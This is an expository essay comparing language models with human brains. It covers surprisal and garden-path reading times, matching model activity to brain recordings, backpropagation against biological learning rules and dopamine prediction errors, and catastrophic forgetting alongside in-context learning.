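More precisely, according to surprisal theory, the time a reader needs for a word grows in proportion to its surprisal. Researchers used to estimate the probabilities needed to test this by asking people to guess the next word. But if none of a hundred people guesses a word, its probability could be one in a thousand or one in a million, a surprisal of about 10 bits or 20 bits. Language models can supply such small probabilities, and on ordinary text their surprisals predict reading times better than human guesses do, as Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) report in *An Existence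 Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*. However, larger models, which predict text better, are worse at predicting how long people take to read it. Perhaps they are trained on so much text that they assign low surprisal to rare names and obscure facts that would slow a person down.

### Sentences that mislead the reader

Sentences like "The suspect sent the file deserves further investigation" are a problem for the theory. Readers first assume the suspect sent the file, so "deserves" makes no sense until they realise somebody sent it to the suspect. Psychologists call these garden-path sentences and measure their difficulty by comparing each one with a version that doesn't mislead, in this case "The suspect who was sent the file deserves further investigation."

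In an earlier experiment, readers pressed a key to reveal one word at a time. Misleading sentences of this type slowed them by more than 300 milliseconds over "deserves" and the next two words. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) reports that GPT-2's surprisal over those words was about 4 bits higher in the misleading version, and that each extra bit slows a reader by about 2 milliseconds in ordinary text. Surprisal therefore predicted a slowdown of about 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times smaller than the one measured.

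One possible reason is that a model can keep several readings of a sentence open at once, while a person commits to one. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested this with networks that predict a sentence's grammatical structure along with its words, and varied how many structures a network could consider, from 1,000 down to one. The predicted slowdown grew with fewer structures but stayed far too small. It was still too small when they removed the correct structure.

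Pressing a key to see each word is an odd way to read, and the time between presses combines everything that might slow a reader down. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead showed whole sentences and tracked people's eyes. The team, based mainly at New York University and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, analysed data from 368 adults. They used 409 sets of surprisal estimates, from models of several designs with up to 12 billion weights. For each set, they worked out from 40 ordinary sentences how much each bit of surprisal affects reading, then used this to predict the difficulty of the misleading sentences.

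The table gives the average extra difficulty of three types of garden-path sentence, compared with versions that don't mislead, at the word that reveals the mistake. The predictions come from the model that most closely matched the readers.

| Measure | Readers | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the word, when the eyes then moved on | 17 ms more | 12 ms more |
| How often the eyes jumped back | 92% more often | 8% more often |
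| Time before moving past the word, including rereading, when the eyes jumped back | 313 ms more | 29 ms more |

On the following word, the extra time when readers looked back rose to 584 milliseconds, and the highest prediction was again 29. When readers carried on without looking back, surprisal roughly explained the extra time, though not perfectly. For sentences like the one about the suspect, readers spent 33 milliseconds longer on the next word, three times what GPT-2's surprisal predicted.

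A different formula linking surprisal to difficulty would not close the gap. Timkey and colleagues compared words in the same surprisal range, 12 to 15 bits, in ordinary and misleading sentences. When readers looked back, they took about 0.8 seconds to get past such a word in ordinary sentences and about 1.8 seconds in misleading ones. No formula based on surprisal alone can account for both times. Better predictors would not help either, since larger models predicted smaller effects, as in the earlier studies.

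The obvious interpretation is that prediction helps a reader recognise a word, while repairing a mistaken reading of the sentence is a separate process that takes its own effort. Timkey and colleagues leave open whether surprisal also accounts for the effort of fitting a word into the sentence when this goes smoothly.

Yoshida and colleagues disagree with the claim that surprisal cannot explain garden-path effects. They trained GPT-2 further on human reading times for garden-path sentences, then tested it on sentences with different verbs. Before this training, the smallest model predicted between 7% and 19% of the human slowdown on the word after the critical one, depending on the type of sentence. Afterwards it predicted between 73% and 83%. Its fit to reading times for ordinary text also improved, and its score on the BLiMP grammar test fell only from 82% to 80%. As a check, they applied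 the same method to a difficulty that psychologists attribute to memory, and their best model predicted only 22% of the human effect.

This shows that some set of word probabilities can account for most of the slowdown. It is weaker evidence that readers have those probabilities in their heads, because the training used the same kind of data that the theory should predict. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge this problem and worry that surprisal theory becomes impossible to refute if researchers may choose any probabilities they like. Their data also came from key presses. A model that gave "deserves" enough surprisal to explain all the rereading would presumably predict far too long a pause for the readers who moved on without rereading, and Timkey and colleagues found that ordinary models already predict that pause about right.

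### Matching a model's activity to a brain's

Researchers also compare what happens inside models and brains, since similar reading times could come from quite different procedures. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) illustrates the usual method, which goes roughly as follows:

1. People listen to a story in a brain scanner, in nine parts. The scanner measures changes in blood flow in thousands of tiny cubes of brain tissue, called voxels.
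2. The researchers run the same story through a language model and record the activations, which are the numbers its units pass on, for each word.
3. They spread these numbers out over time, because blood flow lags several seconds behind the nerve cells.
4. For each voxel, they find the weighted sum of one layer's activations that best matches the signal in eight of the nine parts.
5. They use that sum to predict the signal in the ninth part, and repeat the process until every part has served as the test.

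Each voxel's score is the correlation between its predicted and measured signals, for the best-performing layer. The paper's main finding is that, as a model's command of grammar improves, its activations begin to predict the left half of the brain better than the right. Most people's language areas are on the left, so this is some evidence that the scores reflect language in particular.

Nastase and colleagues (2026) are hopeful about such work in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*. Long lists of numbers like a model's activations can hold the overlapping patterns of a language without explicit rules, and Nastase and colleagues think explaining such a system will take theories unlike those many researchers are used to.

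When a model's activations predict brain responses well, they contain information that also shapes those responses. That information may be as simple as word length or position in the story. A weighted sum of thousands of numbers can also capture a lot of the response by itself. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) therefore separates two claims. Any successful prediction shows that the activations contain useful information. To credit the model in particular, researchers have to show that it predicts better than these simple features and than comparison features matched for timing, word order and capacity to fit data.

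Conwell and colleagues (2025) gave language models captions of 1,000 photographs and used the models to predict activity in the visual areas of four people and six macaque monkeys who had looked at the photographs. The pattern of prediction scores was much the same in both species. Macaques have no language, so the scores cannot show that language shapes what the brain sees. Conwell and colleagues think that text and the visual brain both reflect which things in the world tend to go together.

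Two models with the same score may resemble the brain in different ways. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) found that vision models with nearly identical scores captured different parts of the brain's response.

Prediction is also different from explanation. The Transmitter's *Trading places* gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease. Its side effects can help predict how well it is working because the two tend to occur together, but they don't cause the improvement.

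Using a model to control brain activity is a stricter test than using it to predict that activity. In work presented by the Swiss technical university EPFL (2025), Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a GPT-2 model to choose sentences that would raise or lower activity in people's language areas. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers had to choose the sentences before they knew how the brain would react. But Wang, Prince and colleagues report in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* that some models that predict visual neurons well are poor at generating images that control them.

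### Predicting the model from the brain

All these scores measure how well a model predicts the brain, so a model could score extremely well even if it had everything the brain has and a lot more. In a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026, researchers at York University in Toronto therefore measured how well recorded neurons could predict the activity of each unit in a vision model, which they call reverse predictivity. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 images of ten kinds of thing, including bears, faces, chairs and planes, against various backgrounds, plus 300 drawings and other stylised versions.

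The models predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons could not predict many of the models' units equally well. Neurons from different brains predicted each other about equally well in both directions, which makes it less likely that the researchers had simply recorded too few neurons. The models must be using some features to recognise a bear that the recorded part of the brain does not use, or at least does not make easy to read off. The units that matched the brain were also better at predicting how people behave.

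Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) showed in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that training can change the imbalance. They added a term to a vision model's training objective that pushed the model to concentrate its activity in fewer independent patterns. This raised the share of variation in the model's units that macaque neurons accounted for from 12% to as much as 29%.

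The paper describes the drop in model-to-brain prediction as modest, but it looks larger than that. The combined score for the two directions is 2FR/(F + R), where F is the model-to-brain figure and R the brain-to-model figure, and it rose from about 20% to 31%. Since R rose from 12% to 29%, F must have dropped from around 60% to around 33%, if the paper's averages can be combined this way. The model became easier to predict from the brain partly because it contained less to predict, and it became worse at predicting the brain.

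These studies used vision models, so they are only indirect evidence about language. But they count against inferring that a model works like the brain because it predicts the brain well, an inference people also make about language models.

### "It only predicts words"

The study of misleading sentences shows that human reading involves more than predicting the next word. Millière and Buckner, as described earlier, object to the popular argument that language models only predict words, since that is what they learned to do. They say the argument ignores post-training and confuses the objective that shaped a system with what the system does.

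Suppose the training text contains many sums, such as "347 + 586 = 933". A network can lower its surprisal on the answers by memorising them. That would work for single digits and perhaps for all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers. But there are about 80 billion billion pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than all the sums anyone has written down. To give the right answer a high probability for most of those pairs, a network has to do something that amounts to adding. It would still be predicting the next token, so we can't tell from that description whether a network can add.

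In its crudest form, the argument is that models copy. Millière and Buckner compare this with the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 thought experiment, in which a machine holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table of possible exchanges. Language models do memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity to do so is limited, and they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported, by Levent Alpöge working with Claude.

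Millière and Buckner set out a better sceptical argument, that models do well at interpolation (handling cases similar to those in the training data) but fail unpredictably at extrapolation (handling cases that are not). Sceptics point out that rewording a question has sometimes made a model's performance collapse, and that some impressive test scores came from questions that had leaked into the training text.

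Because there is no agreed measure of how similar two problems are, a sceptic can call any success interpolation after the fact. This makes the argument as hard to refute as surprisal theory with freely chosen probabilities. A machine's new proof of a famous conjecture may well combine familiar techniques, as most human proofs do.

Sceptics are right that the training objective affects how models behave. For example, GPT-4 tended to count 30 letters correctly and 29 wrongly. People have a similar weakness. They misread the sentence about the suspect because "the suspect sent the file" usually means what it seems to mean, though many then look back and correct the mistake. A single next-word prediction has no such step, but models that have learned in post-training to write out their reasoning can go back over it and correct it.

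Sceptics are also right that low surprisal doesn't prove that a network has learned the right procedure. If ten-digit sums are rare in the training text, a network that gets them all wrong will have much the same average surprisal as one that can add.

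## How mistakes change a network and a brain

Surprisal measures how far off a prediction was. To learn from the mistake, a network must turn this one number into a separate change for each of its weights. Language models do this with gradient descent, and a single step takes only a little arithmetic.

Take a network with one weight, whose prediction is the weight times the input. The weight is 0.5 and the input is 2, so the prediction is 1, but the right answer, or target, is 3. A common measure of the error, called the loss, is half the square of the difference:

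loss = ½ × (prediction − target)² = ½ × (1 − 3)² = 2

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Here it equals (prediction − target) × input, which is −2 × 2 = −4. So raising the weight slightly lowers the loss by about four times as much. At a weight of 0.51, for example, the loss is about 1.96. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient from the weight after multiplying it by a small number, the step size. With a step size of 0.1:

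new weight = 0.5 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.9

The prediction rises to 1.8. A second step takes the weight to 1.14 and the prediction to 2.28, and every further step removes 40% of the remaining error. Steps can be too large. With a step size of 0.5, the first step would take the weight to 2.5 and the prediction to 5, as far above the target as it had been below, and the second would return both to their starting values.

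In a language model, the target probability is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. If the model gave "dog" a probability of 0.25 and "dog" came next, its probability minus the target is −0.75, and the correction pushes the output for "dog" up and the outputs for all other tokens down. Developers usually average the corrections from many examples before changing any weights.

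### An early connection's share of a late error

Adding another connection in front of the first one makes the input of 2 pass through an early weight of 1 and then through the late weight of 0.5. The unit in the middle has an activity of 2, and the prediction is still 1. The same correction as before raises the late weight to 0.9. The early weight is harder to correct because its effect on the prediction depends on the late weight. Working out how much each part of a system contributed to an error is called the credit assignment problem.

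Backpropagation finds the corrections for all the weights in one pass from the output back to the input. Nudging each weight in turn to see how the loss changes would take billions of trial runs for each update in a model with billions of weights. Backpropagation first multiplies the error at the output by the late weight, −2 × 0.5 = −1, to get the middle unit's share of the error. It then multiplies that share by the input to get the early weight's gradient, −2, so the early weight rises from 1 to 1.2. In larger networks, where a unit can feed several others, backpropagation multiplies each of their errors by the weight of the connection, adds the results, and multiplies the total by the slope of the unit's own function. The same calculation works for any number of layers.

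With both changes, the prediction becomes 2 × 1.2 × 0.9 = 2.16. The late change alone would have added 0.8 and the early one 0.2, which together would have raised the prediction from 1 to 2. The extra 0.16 appears because backpropagation calculates each weight's correction as if the other weights stayed the same.

### Why brains probably don't do exactly this

Backpropagation corrected the early weight by using the late weight a second time, to pass the error backward. A synapse normally carries signals one way, so a brain would have to send the error back through other synapses whose strengths matched the forward ones. According to *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026), Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem in 1987. *Structural Plasticity as Active Inference* (2025) notes that no known biological mechanism could keep the two sets of strengths perfectly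 equal.

Timing is another difficulty. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) explains that backpropagation needs two separate phases, and the computer has to store every unit's activity from the forward phase for use in the backward one. A child keeps seeing and hearing while her brain learns from a mistake. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) treats locality as the most important constraint, since a synapse can respond only to signals that reach it, while the error arises somewhere else. Real neurons also fire in all-or-nothing spikes, which have no well-defined slope for backpropagation to use.

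These objections rule out a literal copy of the algorithm, but looser versions can learn. In feedback alignment, which *Biologically Plausible Learning via Bidirectional Spike-Based Distillation* (2025) credits to Lillicrap and colleagues (2016), the error travels back through fixed random weights. If the random weight in the example were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the early weight would rise to 1.12, a smaller step in the right direction. A negative random weight would push it the wrong way at first, but during training the forward weights tend to come into rough agreement with the random ones. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* concludes that no alternative yet matches backpropagation's combination of scale and generality. That conclusion is partly about engineering, because it also takes into account how well a method suits existing computer chips.

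### Learning from local signals

The oldest proposal for how synapses change is Hebbian plasticity, often summed up as "cells that fire together wire together". In its simplest form, the change in a connection is the step size times the activity of the sending cell times the activity of the receiving cell. All of this information is available at the synapse, but none of it shows whether the result was right. In the one-weight network, the Hebbian change is 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2, which takes the weight to 0.7 whether the target is 3 or 0. Gradient descent takes the weight to 0.9 if the target is 3 and to 0.3 if the target is 0. A Hebbian rule could help a baby learn which syllables go together, but by itself it would strengthen a toddler's habit of calling cows dogs.

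Hebbian rules also have too short a time window. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* points out that they need two cells to be active within milliseconds of each other, whereas an action and its result are often seconds apart. One answer comes from the hippocampus, a part of the brain that is important for memory. There, a single long electrical event in a cell's dendrites, the branches that receive most of its inputs, can be enough to strengthen inputs that were active within several seconds of it. Researchers call this behavioural timescale plasticity.

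*Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations consistent with behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* tested this in mice learning an odour memory task. Single cells sometimes had large calcium events, which resemble these electrical events, while the mice smelled an odour, and the cells then responded to that odour. When the researchers used light to trigger similar events in chosen cells, those cells also began responding to new odours, so the events were probably a cause of the change. One large change after one experience is very unlike gradient descent's many small corrections. It is still unclear whether the same mechanism operates outside the small area of the hippocampus where researchers have studied it.

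Even a single neuron may use more than one learning rule. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, tracked individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice that were learning a movement. Many neurons there have basal dendrites near the cell body and apical dendrites that reach up towards the brain's surface. Basal synapses grew stronger when they were active while the neuron fired, as a Hebbian rule predicts. Apical synapses grew stronger when they were active together with neighbouring synapses. Blocking the neurons from firing reduced strengthening in the basal dendrites but not in the apical ones. A standard artificial network, by contrast, updates every weight by the same rule.

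### Neurons that get their own error signal

According to *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026), apical dendrites mostly receive feedback from other parts of the brain, while basal dendrites mostly receive signals from the senses. A mismatch between the two could serve as a local error signal, without a separate backward phase. To find out whether such signals exist, researchers need to know which neurons are responsible for a mistake, but they don't know this during ordinary behaviour.

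Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) got round this in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* by deciding which neurons were responsible. They picked two groups of four or five neurons in each mouse's cortex and connected them to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned it away. The mouse got a sugary reward when the pattern reached the target. According to MIT, where the team works, the mice learned the task within a week. Neurons in the helpful group kept up their activity, while those in the unhelpful group became less active.

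The researchers compared the activity in each neuron's apical dendrites with the activity near its cell body. In all six mice, the dendritic signal was relatively strong in the helpful neurons while the error was shrinking, and in the unhelpful neurons while it was growing. A single signal broadcast to every cell would have had the same effect on both groups, so the dendrites were receiving signals that depended on each neuron's role. When the researchers activated inhibitory cells that act on the apical dendrites, these signals vanished and the mice did not learn.

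The study, published in *Nature* in February 2026, is the best evidence so far that a brain gives different neurons different corrections, as backpropagation does. The signals were faint, though. Using the dendrites' activity before the end of a trial, a computer could predict whether the mouse would succeed with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The signals also followed the change in the error instead of its size, unlike in standard backpropagation. Activating the inhibitory cells made the neurons less active overall, which may partly explain why the mice failed to learn. Francioni and colleagues leave open where the signals come from and how far they change synapses, as opposed to helping with the task at that moment.

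### Changing the activity before the weights

Backpropagation changes a network's weights, and its activity changes as a result. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge et al., 2024) proposes that brains work in the opposite order. Under this proposal, called prospective configuration, neurons first settle into the activity that would have produced the right answer, and synapses then change to make that activity more likely next time.

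They derive this from predictive coding, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its own activity and some neurons signal the prediction errors. The network settles so as to make the sum of half the squared errors as small as possible. In the example with two weights:

1. The input stays at 2 and the output is held at the target, 3. The early connection predicts an activity of 2 for the middle unit.
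2. If the middle unit stayed at 2, it would have no error of its own, but the output's prediction would be only 1, an error of 2. The middle unit therefore moves up until a further increase would cost as much as it saved, which happens at 2.8.
3. The middle unit now has an error of 2.8 − 2 = 0.8, and the output has an error of 3 − 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.6.
4. Each weight changes by the step size times the error at its receiving end times the activity at its sending end. The early weight rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 2 to 1.16, and the late one by 0.1 × 1.6 × 2.8 to about 0.95.

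The new prediction is about 2.2, close to backpropagation's 2.16, but the network has divided the correction differently. Song and colleagues explain that the weight changes nearly match backpropagation's if the signal from the target is too weak or brief to move the middle unit much before the weights change. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, therefore treat predictive coding and backpropagation as closely related answers to credit assignment. Their simulated model of the cortex uses separate error neurons to approximate backpropagation and learns continuously, without phases. The simulation shows that neurons could do something close to backpropagation, but it is not evidence that real neurons work this way.

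Song and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon when it sees a river. One day it smells the salmon but can't hear the water because its ear is injured. Backpropagation weakens the connections from the sight of the river, including some that also support the expectation of salmon, so the next day the bear expects the smell of salmon less, even though it smelled salmon the day before. With prospective configuration, the middle units first become less active. The network then predicts too little salmon smell, so it strengthens the connections to smell to compensate. In simulations, networks that learned this way interfered less with what they already knew, and needed fewer examples when they updated after each one. The tests used standard image sets that are very small by current AI standards.

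In an earlier experiment, people moved a stick to a target while a force pushed it off course, one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. After a break without any force, some participants felt the "blue" force on a red background. This changed how they moved on the next blue trial, even though they had felt the force on red. In Song's simulation, backpropagation could not produce this effect. The unit that stood for the blue context was inactive, and backpropagation multiplies each correction by the unit's activity, so the unit's connections did not change. With prospective configuration, the force partly activated the blue unit, so its connections could change.

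This result counts against backpropagation in networks whose activity cannot respond to the outcome before the weights change. It counts less against networks in general, since a language model can read about an outcome and revise its guess about the context without changing any weights. Song's networks also need matching forward and backward connections, so they don't fully avoid the weight transport problem. Song and colleagues reply that connections that start out equal stay equal, because both change by the same amount, and that unequal ones could converge if their old strengths gradually faded. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* objects that such solutions still require the brain to copy the changes accurately, which is difficult with noisy, irregular cells.

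### Dopamine and the reward that was not expected

The closest known match between a learning algorithm and a brain signal involves dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. Many of these neurons respond to the reward prediction error, which in its simplest form is:

reward prediction error = reward received − reward predicted

This error is the same difference between target and prediction as in the one-weight network, with reward as the target. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the idea to experiments on animal learning. In the 1960s, Leon Kamin found that once a rat has learned that one cue predicts an outcome, it learns little about a second cue added to the first. The outcome is no longer a surprise, so there is no error to learn from. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this principle into an equation in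 1972.

In the 1980s, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended it to events that unfold over time. Their algorithm, temporal difference learning, gives every situation a value, which is the total reward the learner expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Its error is:

δ = r + γ × V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward, V is the value of a situation, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an animal has learned that one unit of juice follows a light, so the light has a value of 1. The light comes on without warning, so the error at that moment is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If no juice arrives, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

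In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that dopamine neurons in macaque monkeys behaved almost exactly like this. The neurons fired more for unexpected juice, and for a cue that predicted juice, but not for juice the monkey fully expected. When expected juice failed to come, they fired less. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons they recorded showed this pattern. Later work showed that the signal can cause learning. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment like Kamin's but stimulated rats' dopamine neurons at the time of the expected reward, and the rats then learned about the second cue.

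Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for the circuit that does the subtraction. In the mouse striatum, a region that receives dopamine, they used light to activate a group of neurons whose activity seems to represent value. Dopamine release jumped when the stimulation started and dropped when it stopped, even though the mice had not learned any task. During steady stimulation, release stayed slightly below normal. The formula predicts this too, because when value is constant and there is no reward, the error is γV − V, which is negative if γ is below 1. From these responses they estimated γ at 0.53 per second. One earlier study of mice found 0.56, though another found about 0.9.

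Other results fit less well. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a short tone. One group heard the tone about once a minute and got 50 rewards a day, while the other waited ten minutes between trials and got 6. The first group took an average of 94 trials to learn and the second took 8.8, so both needed about the same total time. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after a tenth as many trials in the second group.

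Temporal difference learning can accommodate this if the step size is ten times larger for the mice that waited, but the formula doesn't explain why it should be. Burke and colleagues favour a different account, in which a reward prompts the brain to look back for cues that preceded it. Dudhabhate and Costa also object that some dopamine neurons don't signal reward errors, and that dopamine supports learning even when there is no reward. They think dopamine may signal errors in many kinds of prediction, not only predictions of reward.

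### What would make it the same process

The problems that pretraining and dopamine help solve are only partly alike. Pretraining reduces errors in predicting text, while dopamine helps animals reduce errors in predicting reward, so dopamine is a closer counterpart to the reinforcement learning that developers use in post-training.

At the level of procedure, dopamine matches the error term in an algorithm but does not solve credit assignment, because largely the same signal reaches many cells at once. Backpropagation works out a separate correction for every weight, even when a language model learns from a reward. If a brain followed the same procedure, each synapse would have to change in proportion to its effect on the final error, including its effect through later synapses. The brain would not need to calculate this in the same order as a computer, or get it exactly right, so feedback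 alignment might qualify if its corrections came close enough. Prospective configuration would be a different procedure, because it changes the blue unit's connections and backpropagation does not.

Nobody has yet made the measurement that would decide this. Francioni and colleagues knew what each neuron contributed to the error, but they recorded activity, not synaptic strength. Wright and colleagues followed single synapses, but in a task where nobody knew how much each neuron contributed. An experiment that combined the two could compare the change in each synapse with the change each theory predicts.

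Computers and brains store the strength of connections differently, whatever that experiment finds. In a computer, a weight is a number that the machine can read at any time and use in either direction. The strength of a synapse depends on its physical structure and chemistry, and other parts of the brain cannot simply look it up.

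## Memory and learning after training

A child who moves house soon learns the new neighbours' names without forgetting the word "dog". A language model's weights, by contrast, normally stay fixed after deployment. Developers could in principle keep training the model, but they usually don't, partly because a network that trains on new material tends to lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

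Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated catastrophic forgetting in 1989 with a small network trained by backpropagation. As French (1999) describes in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, the network first learned 17 sums that include a 1, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right. It then practised 17 sums that include a 2. Its score on the old sums fell to 20% within five rounds of the new practice, 1% after ten and zero after 15.

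People forget more gradually than neural networks do. In a 1959 experiment, Barnes and Underwood had people learn to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The participants forgot the old pairs gradually, but when McCloskey and Cohen gave a neural network a similar task, it lost them abruptly.

Training a network on a new task can make it forget an earlier one because the same weights hold everything it has learned. Suppose a network's prediction is the first input times the first weight plus the second input times the second weight. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the target is 2, and after training both weights are 1. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the target is 0. Training on B lowers the first weight to 0 but leaves the second at 1, because the second input is 0 and so its weight doesn't affect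 the error. Back on task A, the network now predicts 1 instead of 2.

Yet weights of 0 and 2 solve both tasks. If training alternates between A and B, another round of A moves the weights to 0.5 and 1.5, another round of B returns the first to 0, and the next round of A moves them to 0.25 and 1.75. With more rounds, they approach 0 and 2. So the problem comes from learning the tasks one after another, and mixing old examples with new ones avoids it.

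### A fast store and a slow one

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids the problem by dividing learning between two systems, a theory called complementary learning systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly, in patterns that overlap very little, so one memory barely disturbs another. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes slowly and picks up what many experiences have in common. Later, largely during sleep, the hippocampus replays recent experiences to the neocortex. The neocortex therefore learns them a little at a time, mixed with older ones, much like in the alternating training above.

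Some of the evidence comes from Henry Molaison, whose surgeon removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could hardly form lasting memories of new events, although he still remembered his childhood. He got better with practice at drawing while looking in a mirror, but didn't remember practising.

Evidence for replay comes from studies of rats. Some cells in the hippocampus each fire when a rat is in a particular place. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues trained rats in a maze, then used electrical pulses while the rats rested to interrupt the short bursts of activity in which replay happens. These rats learned the maze less well than rats that got the same pulses at other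 moments.

Björn Rasch and colleagues (2007) had volunteers learn the positions of cards while smelling roses. Those who smelled roses again during deep sleep remembered about 97% of what they had known the evening before, compared with 86% for those who didn't. This is good evidence for a fast store and for replay, but less direct evidence that replay protects old memories from new ones, the part of the theory that matters most for the comparison with networks.

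Catastrophic forgetting can also occur in animals and people. French describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds after a signal, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They adapted no faster to the second switch than to the first, as if they had kept nothing of the original learning. Rats that had learned both intervals at the same time could switch between them quickly. French points out that a simple backpropagation network would behave in almost the same way. Rats have both a hippocampus and a neocortex, so having two stores evidently doesn't protect every kind of learning. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) reports that people who learn one new movement after another also show catastrophic interference, but only under some conditions.

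### What models use instead

A language model's closest counterpart to the fast store is in-context learning. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) compares the model's weights to the neocortex, because both learn gradually from a great deal of experience. It compares the context window, the text a model can take in at once, to the hippocampus. The comparison does not extend to replay, because nothing moves from the context window into the weights.

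Developers partly compensate for this by keeping text outside the model. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents or past conversations and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. A model can also write notes to a file and read them later. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 improves its work on long tasks by using its own notes. A man with Molaison's amnesia could use a diary in much the same way, if something reminded him to open it and what he had written was true.

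The slow store changes only when developers train the model again, usually for a new version, and they have to avoid damaging what earlier training achieved. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that repeated rounds of instruction training have worsened models' specialist knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and that training on a sequence of new tasks has weakened their safety behaviour.

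### People and transformers on the same task

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, gave transformers and 530 people a task that both could learn either from the context or by memorising. On each trial, a ring of seven images alternating with seven numbers surrounded a central image. The right answer was the number three steps clockwise from the copy of the central image in the ring. Participants weren't told this rule, but they found out after every trial whether they were right. They could work out the rule or memorise which number went with which image.

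The researchers varied how often each image appeared. The frequency of the image ranked r was proportional to 1/r^α, so all images were equally common at α = 0, while a single image accounted for 92% of the trials at α = 4. The researchers then tested knowledge of the rule with images nobody had seen, and tested memory by placing a familiar image among unfamiliar ones. Guessing would be correct about 10% of the time.

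| Training | Test | People | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images equally common | Rule | 86% | about 100% |
| All images equally common | Memory | 7% | about 10% |
| One image in 92% of trials | Rule | 17% | about 10% |
| One image in 92% of trials | Memory | 97% | nearly 100% |

Varied examples led both people and transformers to learn the rule, while repeated examples led them to memorise. Very few learned to do both until the researchers drew half the trials from an even distribution and half from a skewed one. With that mix, 34% of the people and 62% of the transformers learned to do both.

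The order of the trials affected people and transformers differently. People who had the varied trials before the repetitive ones were better at the rule than people who had them in the reverse order, and they remembered individual images just as well. The transformers lost whichever strategy they had learned first. McCloskey and Cohen found the same kind of forgetting in an older type of network.

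The study also compared how people and transformers applied the rule. People could see the screen only through a small window that they moved around, and those who had learned the rule typically found the matching image and then moved on three steps. The transformer, which processes the whole ring at once, first linked every image to the number three steps ahead and then searched for the match. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield see these as the same two operations, though the order is reversed and the person links only one image. The transformers had only two layers, so the similarity may not carry over to large language models. The behavior described as in-context learning also depends on the weights, because training put the rule there.

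On some tasks, people learn better when they practice one kind of problem at a time, whereas this usually makes neural networks forget what they learned earlier. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) argues that a single network that learns both in context and by changing its weights can reproduce several such human patterns.

### A map the model doesn't use

In-context learning can also leave a model with information it cannot use. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (ACL 2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid, then gave language models a long list of words produced by wandering from square to neighbouring square. As the list grew, the models' activations for the words took on the layout of the grid, with words from neighbouring squares close together.

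The models then had to use the grid to apply a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below, to a new word after seeing examples. Four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights mostly failed, reaching only about 40% accuracy even in the easiest grid settings. Some got over 75% when each word's coordinates were written out, so the rule was not the main difficulty. The models' activations also matched the grid less well when the words came up again in the examples. A person who has wandered around a new town for a week can usually say which shop is two streets south of the station, but Lepori and colleagues did not give their task to people.

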